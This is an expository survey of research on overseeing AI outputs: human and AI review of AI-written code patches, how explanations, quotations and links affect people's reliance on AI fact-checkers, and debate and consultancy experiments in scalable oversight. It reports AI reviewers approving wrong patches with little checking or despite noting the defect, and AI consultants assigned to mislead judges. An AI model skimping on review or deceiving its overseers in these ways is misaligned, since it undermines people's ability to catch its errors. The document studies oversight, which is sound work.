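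Of the 21 reviewers who saw the comment, 14 found the third bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who saw no comment. This doesn't clearly show that the comment distracted them, but with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. In the other change, a comment about a more familiar type of bug made no clear difference. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as reminders. A single comment may prompt a reviewer to look for similar bugs elsewhere, but a finished review with nine comments may make her think someone has already done the searching.

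### When an AI wrote the code

Newer experiments have studied how people review code that an AI wrote, or supposedly wrote, but they measure attention and preferences more than faults found. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they read human-written code with and without a label saying that an AI had generated it. The participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but their eye movements did not indicate that they read it more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch.

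Tests can't help a reviewer choose between two patches that both pass. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to make this choice. After each choice, the researchers told them that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, although AI models had written both. Most participants ignored this information, but the group showed some tendency to switch to the supposedly human patch, and some admitted to the bias.

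AI-written code may get no review at all. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, had more mixed results. The share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to around 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had requested it from the agent. Whether AI-written code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

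It isn't clear that lighter review has let more bugs through. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers who submitted AI-labelled pull requests were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may simply have been busier. He and colleagues call the bug-fix result suggestive because they couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same code as the earlier pull request.

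### OpenAI's reviewer and the price of a comment

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI trained for Codex, its coding product. Earlier AI reviewers usually saw only the diff and at most a few surrounding lines, which is fast but hides how a change affects the rest of the program. With only the diff, GPT-5 made many useful comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the project's whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

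This is the developer's own evaluation of its product. GPT-5 also gained repository access and the ability to run code at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much either would have helped alone.

OpenAI doesn't want its reviewer to mention every possible problem, because someone has to check each comment. The company weighs a finding by this formula:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

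P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right. Suppose a bug would take 300 minutes to fix after release, a developer needs 10 minutes to check the warning, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes through distraction and lost trust. If the warning has a 50% chance of being right, its value is 150 − 10 − 10 = 130 minutes. It is worth showing if its chance of being right is above about 9%. A warning about a typo that would save only 5 minutes isn't worth showing even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes 10.

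A reviewer that follows this rule leaves some possible problems unreported, so a review with no comments doesn't mean that it found none. OpenAI deliberately accepted somewhat more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and call this overreliance a serious risk.

Inside OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and to 46% on pull requests that Codex wrote entirely. These rates compare well with earlier research cited in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), in which 60% to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved. But an author can act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one, and neither rate accounts for bugs the reviewer never mentioned. The same model writes and reviews code for Codex, so the code and the review may share errors.

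### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents will replace human inspection. A person reads a diff, while an agent can read the full file, the test suite and the project's documentation, then write a fix and run the tests. Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models most of these advantages. The models had the original bug report and the whole repository, and could run the existing tests and write their own. They had no internet access and did not see the scoring tests.

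The 90 patches came from AI agents that had tried to fix reported problems in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Every patch had already passed the tests of a standard benchmark. The 55 wrong ones were plausible but wrong, and almost all of them failed a stricter set of tests. The researchers varied the models' effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers. The last column leaves out 32 patches whose status is in dispute:

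| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Wrong patches accepted, without the disputed 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 12 of 23 (52%) |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | 9 of 23 (39%) |
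| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 12 of 23 (52%) |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | 11 of 23 (48%) |

Every setting accepted at least 45% of the 55 wrong patches. More effort helped, but Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort, while Sonnet and Haiku improved more clearly at high. If one in six incoming patches were wrong, as in the data the sample came from, review by Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%.

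At low effort, Opus ran no tests in 23 of its 90 reviews and Sonnet ran none in 34, though both had the tools to run them. Opus also approved 18 patches at low effort without any of the intermediate reasoning that these models can do before answering. Twelve of those patches were correct, so part of its low false-alarm rate came from approving without much checking. At medium effort, Opus ran more tests and also reasoned more, so the study can't show how much of the improvement over low effort came from running code.

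The dispute arises because the stricter tests are based on the official fix, which may do more than the bug report asked. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that the report required the tested behaviour for 6 of the wrong patches and did not require it for 32. It found 14 unclear, and the remaining three had no failing test. If the 32 patches did everything the report asked, the reviewers who approved them were right. But Opus was also one of the models under test, and no person checked its judgements. Excluding the 32 patches lowers acceptance rates to between 35% and 74%, and the benefit of high effort is no longer statistically clear.

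In 111 of the 290 reviews that approved a wrong patch, the model's written feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. A person who read only the verdict would have missed it. The model may have treated the behaviour as something the bug report didn't require, or the defect as less serious than it was.

Opus had probably also seen many of the official fixes during training. Given only the bug report, it could reproduce 67% of the lines in those fixes that didn't appear in the report. But it accepted more wrong patches when its review drew on memory of the fix (71%, compared with 46% otherwise). It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, though the patches in those reviews may also have been harder to judge.

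Two of the three authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Zax Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that has an AI review code before developers can submit it, and Hanling Zhang is a member of the company. The main result does little to promote such a product, but the study also compares settings that the company's customers would pay for. An AI agent running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper, which the authors then reviewed.

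### What running the code adds

Reading can be enough for a short program. In Farrag (2026), *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, six AI models reviewed Python and Java programs, nearly always without tools. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. Those programs fit on a page or so, and their bugs were planted. The Django patches changed a large codebase and had already passed one set of tests, so error rates for the programs and the patches aren't directly comparable.

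In one good rejection from Farrag's experiment, Claude Haiku reviewed a program that was supposed to find the largest number that divides two others, such as 7 for 35 and 21. Haiku traced the calculation and found that the program replaced 35 and 21 with 14 and 21, then kept producing 14 and 21 forever. A developer can confirm this by running the program on 35 and 21, so the failing input is a certificate.

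Running code makes such certificates easier to find and to check. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, 216 of the 232 rejections came with a specific input and its result, or a command the model had run and its output. No single example can establish an approval in the same way. A program that takes two whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 has a trillion possible inputs, and 1,000 passing tests cover one in a billion of them. A machine-checked proof can cover them all, but most software doesn't have one.

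"All tests pass" is therefore a summary that leaves out which inputs the tests tried, what results they expected, and whether they compared any output with those results. Farrag found that the test code released with an earlier study contained the right comparisons for one set of programming problems but never ran them, so a program could pass while giving wrong answers to every problem in the set. Farrag also audited the programs against the strongest public tests available, and new inputs later exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed.

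An AI that writes the code and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that AI-written tests often run and pass but catch fewer faults than tests written by people.

Running the code also doesn't help if nobody knows what the right answer is. A program that charges one flat tax rate where the law sets several bands runs without errors, and it will pass a test written by someone who shares the mistake. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment with bugs like this, which break a rule of some profession. AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how easily it could guess the rule from the code.

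Developers can check a test suite by breaking the code on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. If the monthly report's test still passes after someone changes a plus sign to a minus in the calculation of the total, the test doesn't check the total.

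## Which parts of an AI's report help people catch its mistakes?

A code reviewer who doubts an AI's report can run the program, but someone checking a factual claim has to rely on what the AI shows her and what she can look up. Besides its verdict, an AI fact-checker can supply a written explanation, quotations, whole documents, links and a confidence score. Researchers have varied these parts to see which help people notice a wrong verdict.

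The useful figures show people's accuracy separately for the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong. Average accuracy is a poor guide here because people who simply follow a usually accurate AI will score well.

### Explanations are quick to read and easy to believe

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison in which 80 people each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool other players. One group saw only the claims. Four other groups also saw, respectively, ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation based on those passages, a pair of ChatGPT explanations arguing for and against the claim, and the passages together with the single explanation.

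People with only the claim were right 59% of the time. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%, and people with explanations took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. Explanations seem the better bargain until the results are split by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right answer:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
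|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help, which is overreliance in the strict sense. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so a person who copied its answer every time would have been right more often than the average reader of its explanations.

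People given both the explanation and the passages took the longest, 2.7 minutes per claim, and didn't clearly do better than people given the passages alone. With only 16 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

The passages lacked some of the evidence needed to judge nearly one claim in five. ChatGPT was right about 68% of these claims and 80% of the others, and people also did worse on the claims with missing evidence. Reading what an AI has retrieved protects a checker from mistakes in the AI's reasoning, but not from gaps in its search.

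*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with explanations from a later model, GPT-4o. The study's 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions with the help of AI responses, half of which were wrong. Adding an explanation raised participants' accuracy from 67% to 78% when the AI was right and lowered it from 22% to 17% when the AI was wrong. Among people who had received a wrong answer, an explanation also reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

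### Contradictions give errors away

Some people in the experiment by Si and colleagues recognized that an explanation was wrong, and the reason they gave most often was that it contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT's response labeled this false but also stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, New York.

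Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of their twelve wrong explanations. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own figures put 213 million of the continent's 430 million people there, which is about half. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. Three questions are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

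Asking an AI to argue for both answers can expose such contradictions. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, paired explanations raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims where the single explanation was wrong. On the other claims, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, because ChatGPT could also argue convincingly for a false answer. For example, one false claim said that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT correctly said he ranked fifth when it argued against the claim but said third when it argued for it, and some people believed the false explanation.

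In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also let people question the AI. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to a chatbot running GPT-3.5 but couldn't look anything up. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. When asked the questions directly, it had answered three of each person's four correctly.

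Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others on the questions the chatbot had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, they were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the chatbot's own accuracy of 75%.

In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception. It would also fail to catch omissions, because an AI can leave the refund on invoice 212 out of its report and still write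 a consistent one.

### Links and documents

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links helped people more than explanations did. Adding three links to the AI's answer, without an explanation, raised people's accuracy from 67% to 73% when the answer was right and from 22% to 32% when it was wrong. When the answer came with both links and an explanation, accuracy on wrong answers was only 23%.

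People opened at least one link in only 22% to 28% of cases, but that could be enough to explain the ten-point gain. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, about 28% opened a link, so the gain would follow if a little over a third of them changed their minds. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected the AI's answer when the links contradicted it. Others trusted an answer more just because it came with links. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, but AI systems sometimes cite sources that don't exist or don't support the answer, and people who never open the links won't notice.

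In *Show me the evidence*, 208 participants each saw eight claims. For each claim, one page showed an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that opened with a click. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. The AI's verdict was wrong for half the claims.

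In early trials, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true or false. People reinvestigated the claims by reading the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people judge an AI's output, so they turned the task into verdict review by changing the choice to "use AI prediction" or "do more research" and setting a limit of five minutes per claim.

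People used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation clearly changed these rates. But explanations reduced how many documents people opened. Without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. People who trusted the AI more also reported using the documents less.

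The certainty figure influenced participants even though it couldn't help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high certainty was equally common among both. Participants used the prediction 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low.

The experiment can't show how much access to the documents contributed to the gap between 73% and 36%, because every participant could open them. *Show me the evidence* nevertheless says that accessible evidence has "powerful effects". Sun (2026), one of the researchers, acknowledges in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that because the evidence was so easy to reach, it may have made up for weaknesses in the explanations and masked differences between them. There was also no group without the AI's verdict, so nobody knows how many of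 the wrong predictions people would have rejected on their own.

The experiment does show that people will open evidence when it is one click away. Only three of the 208 participants never opened any, whereas earlier studies found that 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside pages. Convenience may not be the only reason, since the explanations also referred to the documents and fact-checking may have seemed more serious than answering trivia. Some participants who opened the documents judged them by appearance. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and participants tended to trust passages that contained statistics.

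### Sending uncertain cases to people

Researchers have to show the evidence to some people and not to others to find out what it contributes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Google DeepMind that did this and also tested whether an AI can identify which of its verdicts need a human check.

They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users, such as a statement that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. The researchers then built an AI fact-checker that works in five steps:

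1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations, which a program checks against the search results word for word.
4. Explain what the evidence implies about each claim and judge whether the claim is accurate.
5. Judge the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim in it is.

The AI repeated this 50 times for each sentence. After discarding badly formatted attempts, the researchers took the most common judgement as the verdict and the share of those remaining that produced it as the AI's confidence. If 24 of 40 usable attempts resulted in "accurate", the verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.6. Since there were only two possible verdicts, confidence ran from 0.5 to 1.

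The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while the human raters judged 75.1% correctly without its help. The raters, recruited online, could search the web but weren't trained fact-checkers.

Although the AI was more accurate overall, the raters did better where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. So Jain and colleagues used the raters' vote on these 280 sentences and accepted the AI's verdict on the other 1,638. That raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

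This kind of routing works only if the AI's confidence falls when its accuracy falls, and people's accuracy doesn't fall as far on the same cases. The researchers picked the 0.62 threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

### Ten ways to show the same fact-check

Jain and colleagues then divided raters into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group saw no AI material, and the others saw different combinations of the AI's search results, quotations, reasoning, judgements and confidence, or two complete fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts. Everyone could still search the web, so the AI material only made it easier to find evidence that raters could already reach.

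On the 280 uncertain sentences, only one display clearly raised accuracy. It showed the search results and the selected quotations but left out the AI's reasoning and judgements. The table compares it with no display and with one that added both:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI material | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
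| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgements | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences.)

Quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. The AI may often have found good evidence and then misjudged it. If so, raters who saw only the evidence could still judge it correctly. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgements made raters agree with it more often whether it was right or wrong, and the resulting gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out.

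Raters who saw only the AI's judgement and its confidence also did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, even though the AI's confidence was low in all of these verdicts. Raters who saw the judgement alone, or reasoning without judgements, did worse too, but those differences were not statistically clear. The results therefore don't show that a bare verdict is harmless.

Search results without the selected quotations made little difference. Raters took longer with every display than they did unaided, and this one took them longest. The opposing fact-checks neither helped nor misled raters. They consisted of a single round, without the replies that a longer debate allows, and had about twice as much text as any other display. The AI had not been trained to argue for both sides.

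The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If individual raters always responded at the rates in the table, quotations alone would give higher accuracy than the fuller display when the AI was right less than about 74% of the time, and the fuller display would do better above that. But above about 76%, accepting the AI's verdicts would beat both, so reading its reasoning and judgements would be the best option only between those two figures. Real raters would probably respond differently on easier sentences, and several raters voting together would do better than one. Still, Jain and colleagues saw the same tendency in their data. Where the AI was more confident, some fuller displays did better than quotations, but the AI did better still on its own.

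### Why the help stopped helping

To combine routing with the best display, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. A majority vote of these raters was right about 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. Approximate counts, worked out from the published percentages, show where the improvement came from:

| Correct verdicts | AI alone | Unaided people on uncertain cases | People with quotations on uncertain cases |
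|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident (1,638 sentences) | 1,513 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| AI uncertain (280 sentences) | 169 | 200 | 237 |
| All 1,918 sentences | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) | 1,750 (91.3%) |

The first row never changes because no person looks at those sentences. The AI got about 125 of them wrong, which is more than half of all its errors. With both routing and quotations in use, these confident mistakes made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors.

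The comparison between 89.3% and 91.3% also makes the quotations look more helpful than they were. The unaided ratings came from the first experiment, and the later one was open to everyone who had already taken part, so many of its raters had practice.

A final round of experiments suggests that practice mattered a great deal. By then, unaided raters judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. That was slightly better than earlier raters had done with quotations, and quotations no longer gave a clear benefit. With routing, accuracy on the whole set was 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations. The complete display, which included the AI's judgements and confidence, now lowered individual raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%.

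This is probably because the raters had learned to find good evidence themselves. The AI's quotations then helped them little, but its verdict could still mislead them. Weaker raters may also have dropped out over time, which would raise the average even if no one had learned anything.

Motivation may have a similar effect. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were correct. Unaided raters then did better on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67%, up from 61%), and quotations no longer gave a statistically clear advantage. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning still followed its wrong judgements despite the bonus, so carelessness is probably not the only cause.

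The AI in these experiments was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the sentences dated from late 2023 and early 2024. Ordinary raters might do better than a stronger AI in fewer cases, and raters might need to be more skilled to add anything.

### Looking things up after seeing the answer

A checker who sees quotations without a verdict has evidence and must also form her own view. The two studies by Recchia and colleagues help separate the benefits of each.

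In the first study, participants recorded an answer before talking to the chatbot. Their answers were independent but had little basis, since they were right only 55% of the time on questions with two possible answers. They were easily swayed, and the average probability they assigned to the chatbot's answer rose from 53% before the conversation to 81% after it. Committing to an answer first gave veterinary radiologists some protection from bad advice, but they had the X-ray in front of them when they answered.

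In the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, again on law, medicine and Lojban. For each question, the freelancers made a guess, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

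The list of suggested questions didn't help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert to something useful.

After searching the web, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so searching helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. Confidence in wrong answers also rose in a later group who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer.

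Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A person who confirms several details in the AI's answer may become surer of its conclusion, even though the mistake is elsewhere. Difficult questions could have a similar effect without any bias, if the web pages people find are misleading. In the Google DeepMind experiment, unaided raters also did worse on the sentences the AI got wrong, although they had not seen its verdicts.

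To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a large group that does the same research without seeing the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues separately recruited only ten people to answer the questions using web searches alone. Those ten were right 73% of the time, about the same as the people who had read GPT-4's answers.

Even so, agreement from the ten would be stronger evidence that an answer is right. If their errors were independent of GPT-4's, an answer that GPT-4 and one of the ten both reached would be right about 89% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. The true figure is probably lower, because some questions were hard for both.

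Many of the people who read GPT-4's answers seem to have followed them, judging by the spread of scores. Most of the 106 freelancers scored close to GPT-4's 75%, with a standard deviation of four to six percentage points. The standard deviation was 12 points among the ten who worked without it. Two of those ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than anyone who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly everyone who had.

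## Can a judge who sees only the arguments find the right answer?

The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers could search the web, but in much of the research on scalable oversight, the judge has to decide using only what the AIs tell her. These judges usually do better than chance, and they tend to do better after hearing two debaters than one consultant. But AI judges did better still when researchers gave them the underlying evidence instead of the arguments.

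### Hiding the text from the judge

Most of the early experiments share one design:

1. Researchers take a story of about 5,000 words and a question about it with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The usual source is QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, many of them about old science fiction that few people know.
2. Two debaters read the story. The researchers assign each of them an answer, so one debater has to defend the wrong one.
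3. The judge sees the question and both answers but not the story.
4. The debaters write short arguments and may quote from the story. In some versions, software compares each quotation with the text and marks it as verified if it matches word for word.
5. The judge picks an answer, and the researchers compare it with the answer key.

Consultancy works the same way, except that only one side argues. Researchers usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only half the time.

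A verified quotation can still mislead. The dataset in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about what showed the humility of a space pilot called Si. The right answer is that he didn't expect the people in a fancy bar to treat him as a celebrity. The writer defending the wrong answer, his behaviour at a banquet in his honour, quoted a real passage in which Si would have liked something more tangible than a gold watch. Software would verify that quotation, but the judge can't tell from it how Si behaved at the banquet, and she won't learn about the bar unless the other debater quotes that scene.

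### From no effect to 84%

Parrish and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story, so the text was only partly hidden from them. Some workers also saw short extracts chosen by the people defending each answer, and others saw the extracts plus an argument of up to 500 characters for each side. The extracts raised accuracy, but adding the arguments had no clear effect.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the wrong one. The team therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

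Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely and found a clear benefit. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 students from New York University's debating team. After each round, the judge stated how likely she thought each answer was and chose whether to continue. Her score was:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

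Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and *t* is the number of extra rounds she asked for. A judge who gives each answer 50% and asks for no extra rounds scores −1 whichever answer is right. One who gives an answer 90% after two extra rounds scores −0.25 if that answer is right and −3.42 if it is wrong. Judges therefore do better if they are confident only when they have good reason and stop when another round would teach them little.

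Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Their average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The consultancy judges would have scored better by answering 50% immediately, because they were too often confident when they were wrong.

Michael and colleagues also read the sessions in which judges chose the wrong answer. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. An opponent can solve this problem of omission by quoting the missing passage. Judges saw less of the story in debates than in consultancies (3.5% versus 5.8% on average), yet they did better in debates. But the remedy depends on a good opponent, and in 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater didn't use important evidence when it was needed.

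When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and was bad at defending wrong answers. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, they deceived the judge in 40% of sessions, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a benefit with AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. The debates ran for three rounds, with verified quotations. The table shows how often judges were right in the two studies:

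| Study | Debaters and consultants | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% | about 89% (other readers) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 50% (chance) | 80% | 78% | about 89% (other readers) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% (other readers) |
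| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 88% in the third row is not directly comparable to the 89% for people who read the story, because the two figures come from different people and different questions. QuALITY measured the 89% on a wider set of hard questions, with four possible answers instead of two and no time limit. Both debate studies kept only questions that all of those readers had answered correctly, so people with the text would probably have exceeded 89% on them. Michael and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 92.5% for their own questions. Only the last row compares a judge with and without the text in the same study, and there debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between no help and the whole text.

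Much of the judges' accuracy came from quotations. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, AI judges did best with the debaters' quotations alone, worse with quotations and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily without quotations. The raters at Google DeepMind likewise did best on uncertain claims when they saw the AI's quotations without its reasoning. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings with verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would be unable to check it.

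### When the judge gets the text

If a short article contains the answer, the judge should read the article. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested four AI judges on nine sets of questions, three of which came with an article. All four judges were most accurate when they had the article and answered the question directly. For all but the weakest judge, debate came next, ahead of consultancy and of answering without the article.

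Hidden-text experiments are meant to represent the harder task of overseeing an AI that knows or understands more than the overseer does. They create that gap by withholding a few thousand words that the judge could easily have understood, so she can see what the decisive passage means once a debater quotes it. But a person judging a dispute about advanced physics might have all the evidence and still be unable to follow it.

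Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone on the six sets of questions without an article, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate on the text-only questions. Debate still beat consultancy. The researchers suspect that AI models have had much more practice answering questions than judging debates, so training judges for the task might improve the results.

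The stories also contain everything needed to answer the questions, and a program can verify any quotation from them. Real evidence may be incomplete, and two debaters who have read only the company's ledger can't reveal a payment it leaves out. Many experts also rely on knowledge they can't quote from any document.

Consultancy is also an unusually weak alternative to debate in these experiments, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. A real AI would normally give the answer it thought was right. Kenton and colleagues also tested an AI that chose its own answer. On the questions with articles, it chose the right answer 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate after hearing it alone than after hearing it debate an opponent. But judges who heard it alone were about equally likely to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, they rejected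 many more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

Suppose an AI is right on 88 of 100 questions, and an opponent leads the judge to reject half of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. She catches 6 errors but also rejects about 13 right answers, so her accuracy is about 81%, compared with 88% if she always believed the AI. At those rates, debate would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than 23% of the time. Debate could still be worthwhile with a more reliable AI if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

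### Examining one disputed step

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They wanted the debaters to narrow a large disagreement to something small enough for the judge to check, so that the judge would do more than read two sets of arguments and pick the better one.

The 400 invoices provide a simple case. Suppose one AI says that they add up to £1,000,000 and another says that the true total is lower. The judge has no time to add them up, so the debate proceeds like this:

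1. The first AI states a total for invoices 1 to 200 and another for 201 to 400. The two must add up to £1,000,000.
2. If £1,000,000 is wrong, at least one of those totals is wrong too. The second AI picks the half it disputes.
3. The first AI splits that half in two, and they continue until a single invoice remains.
4. The judge opens that invoice and compares it with the amount the first AI stated.

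The judge can settle a question about all 400 invoices by checking just one, which takes at most nine splits to reach. A million invoices would take only 20. If the first AI is honest, every total it gives is correct, so the last invoice will match its figure whichever halves the opponent picks. If the AI has given a false total, a competent opponent can keep picking the half that contains the error until it reaches an invoice that doesn't match.

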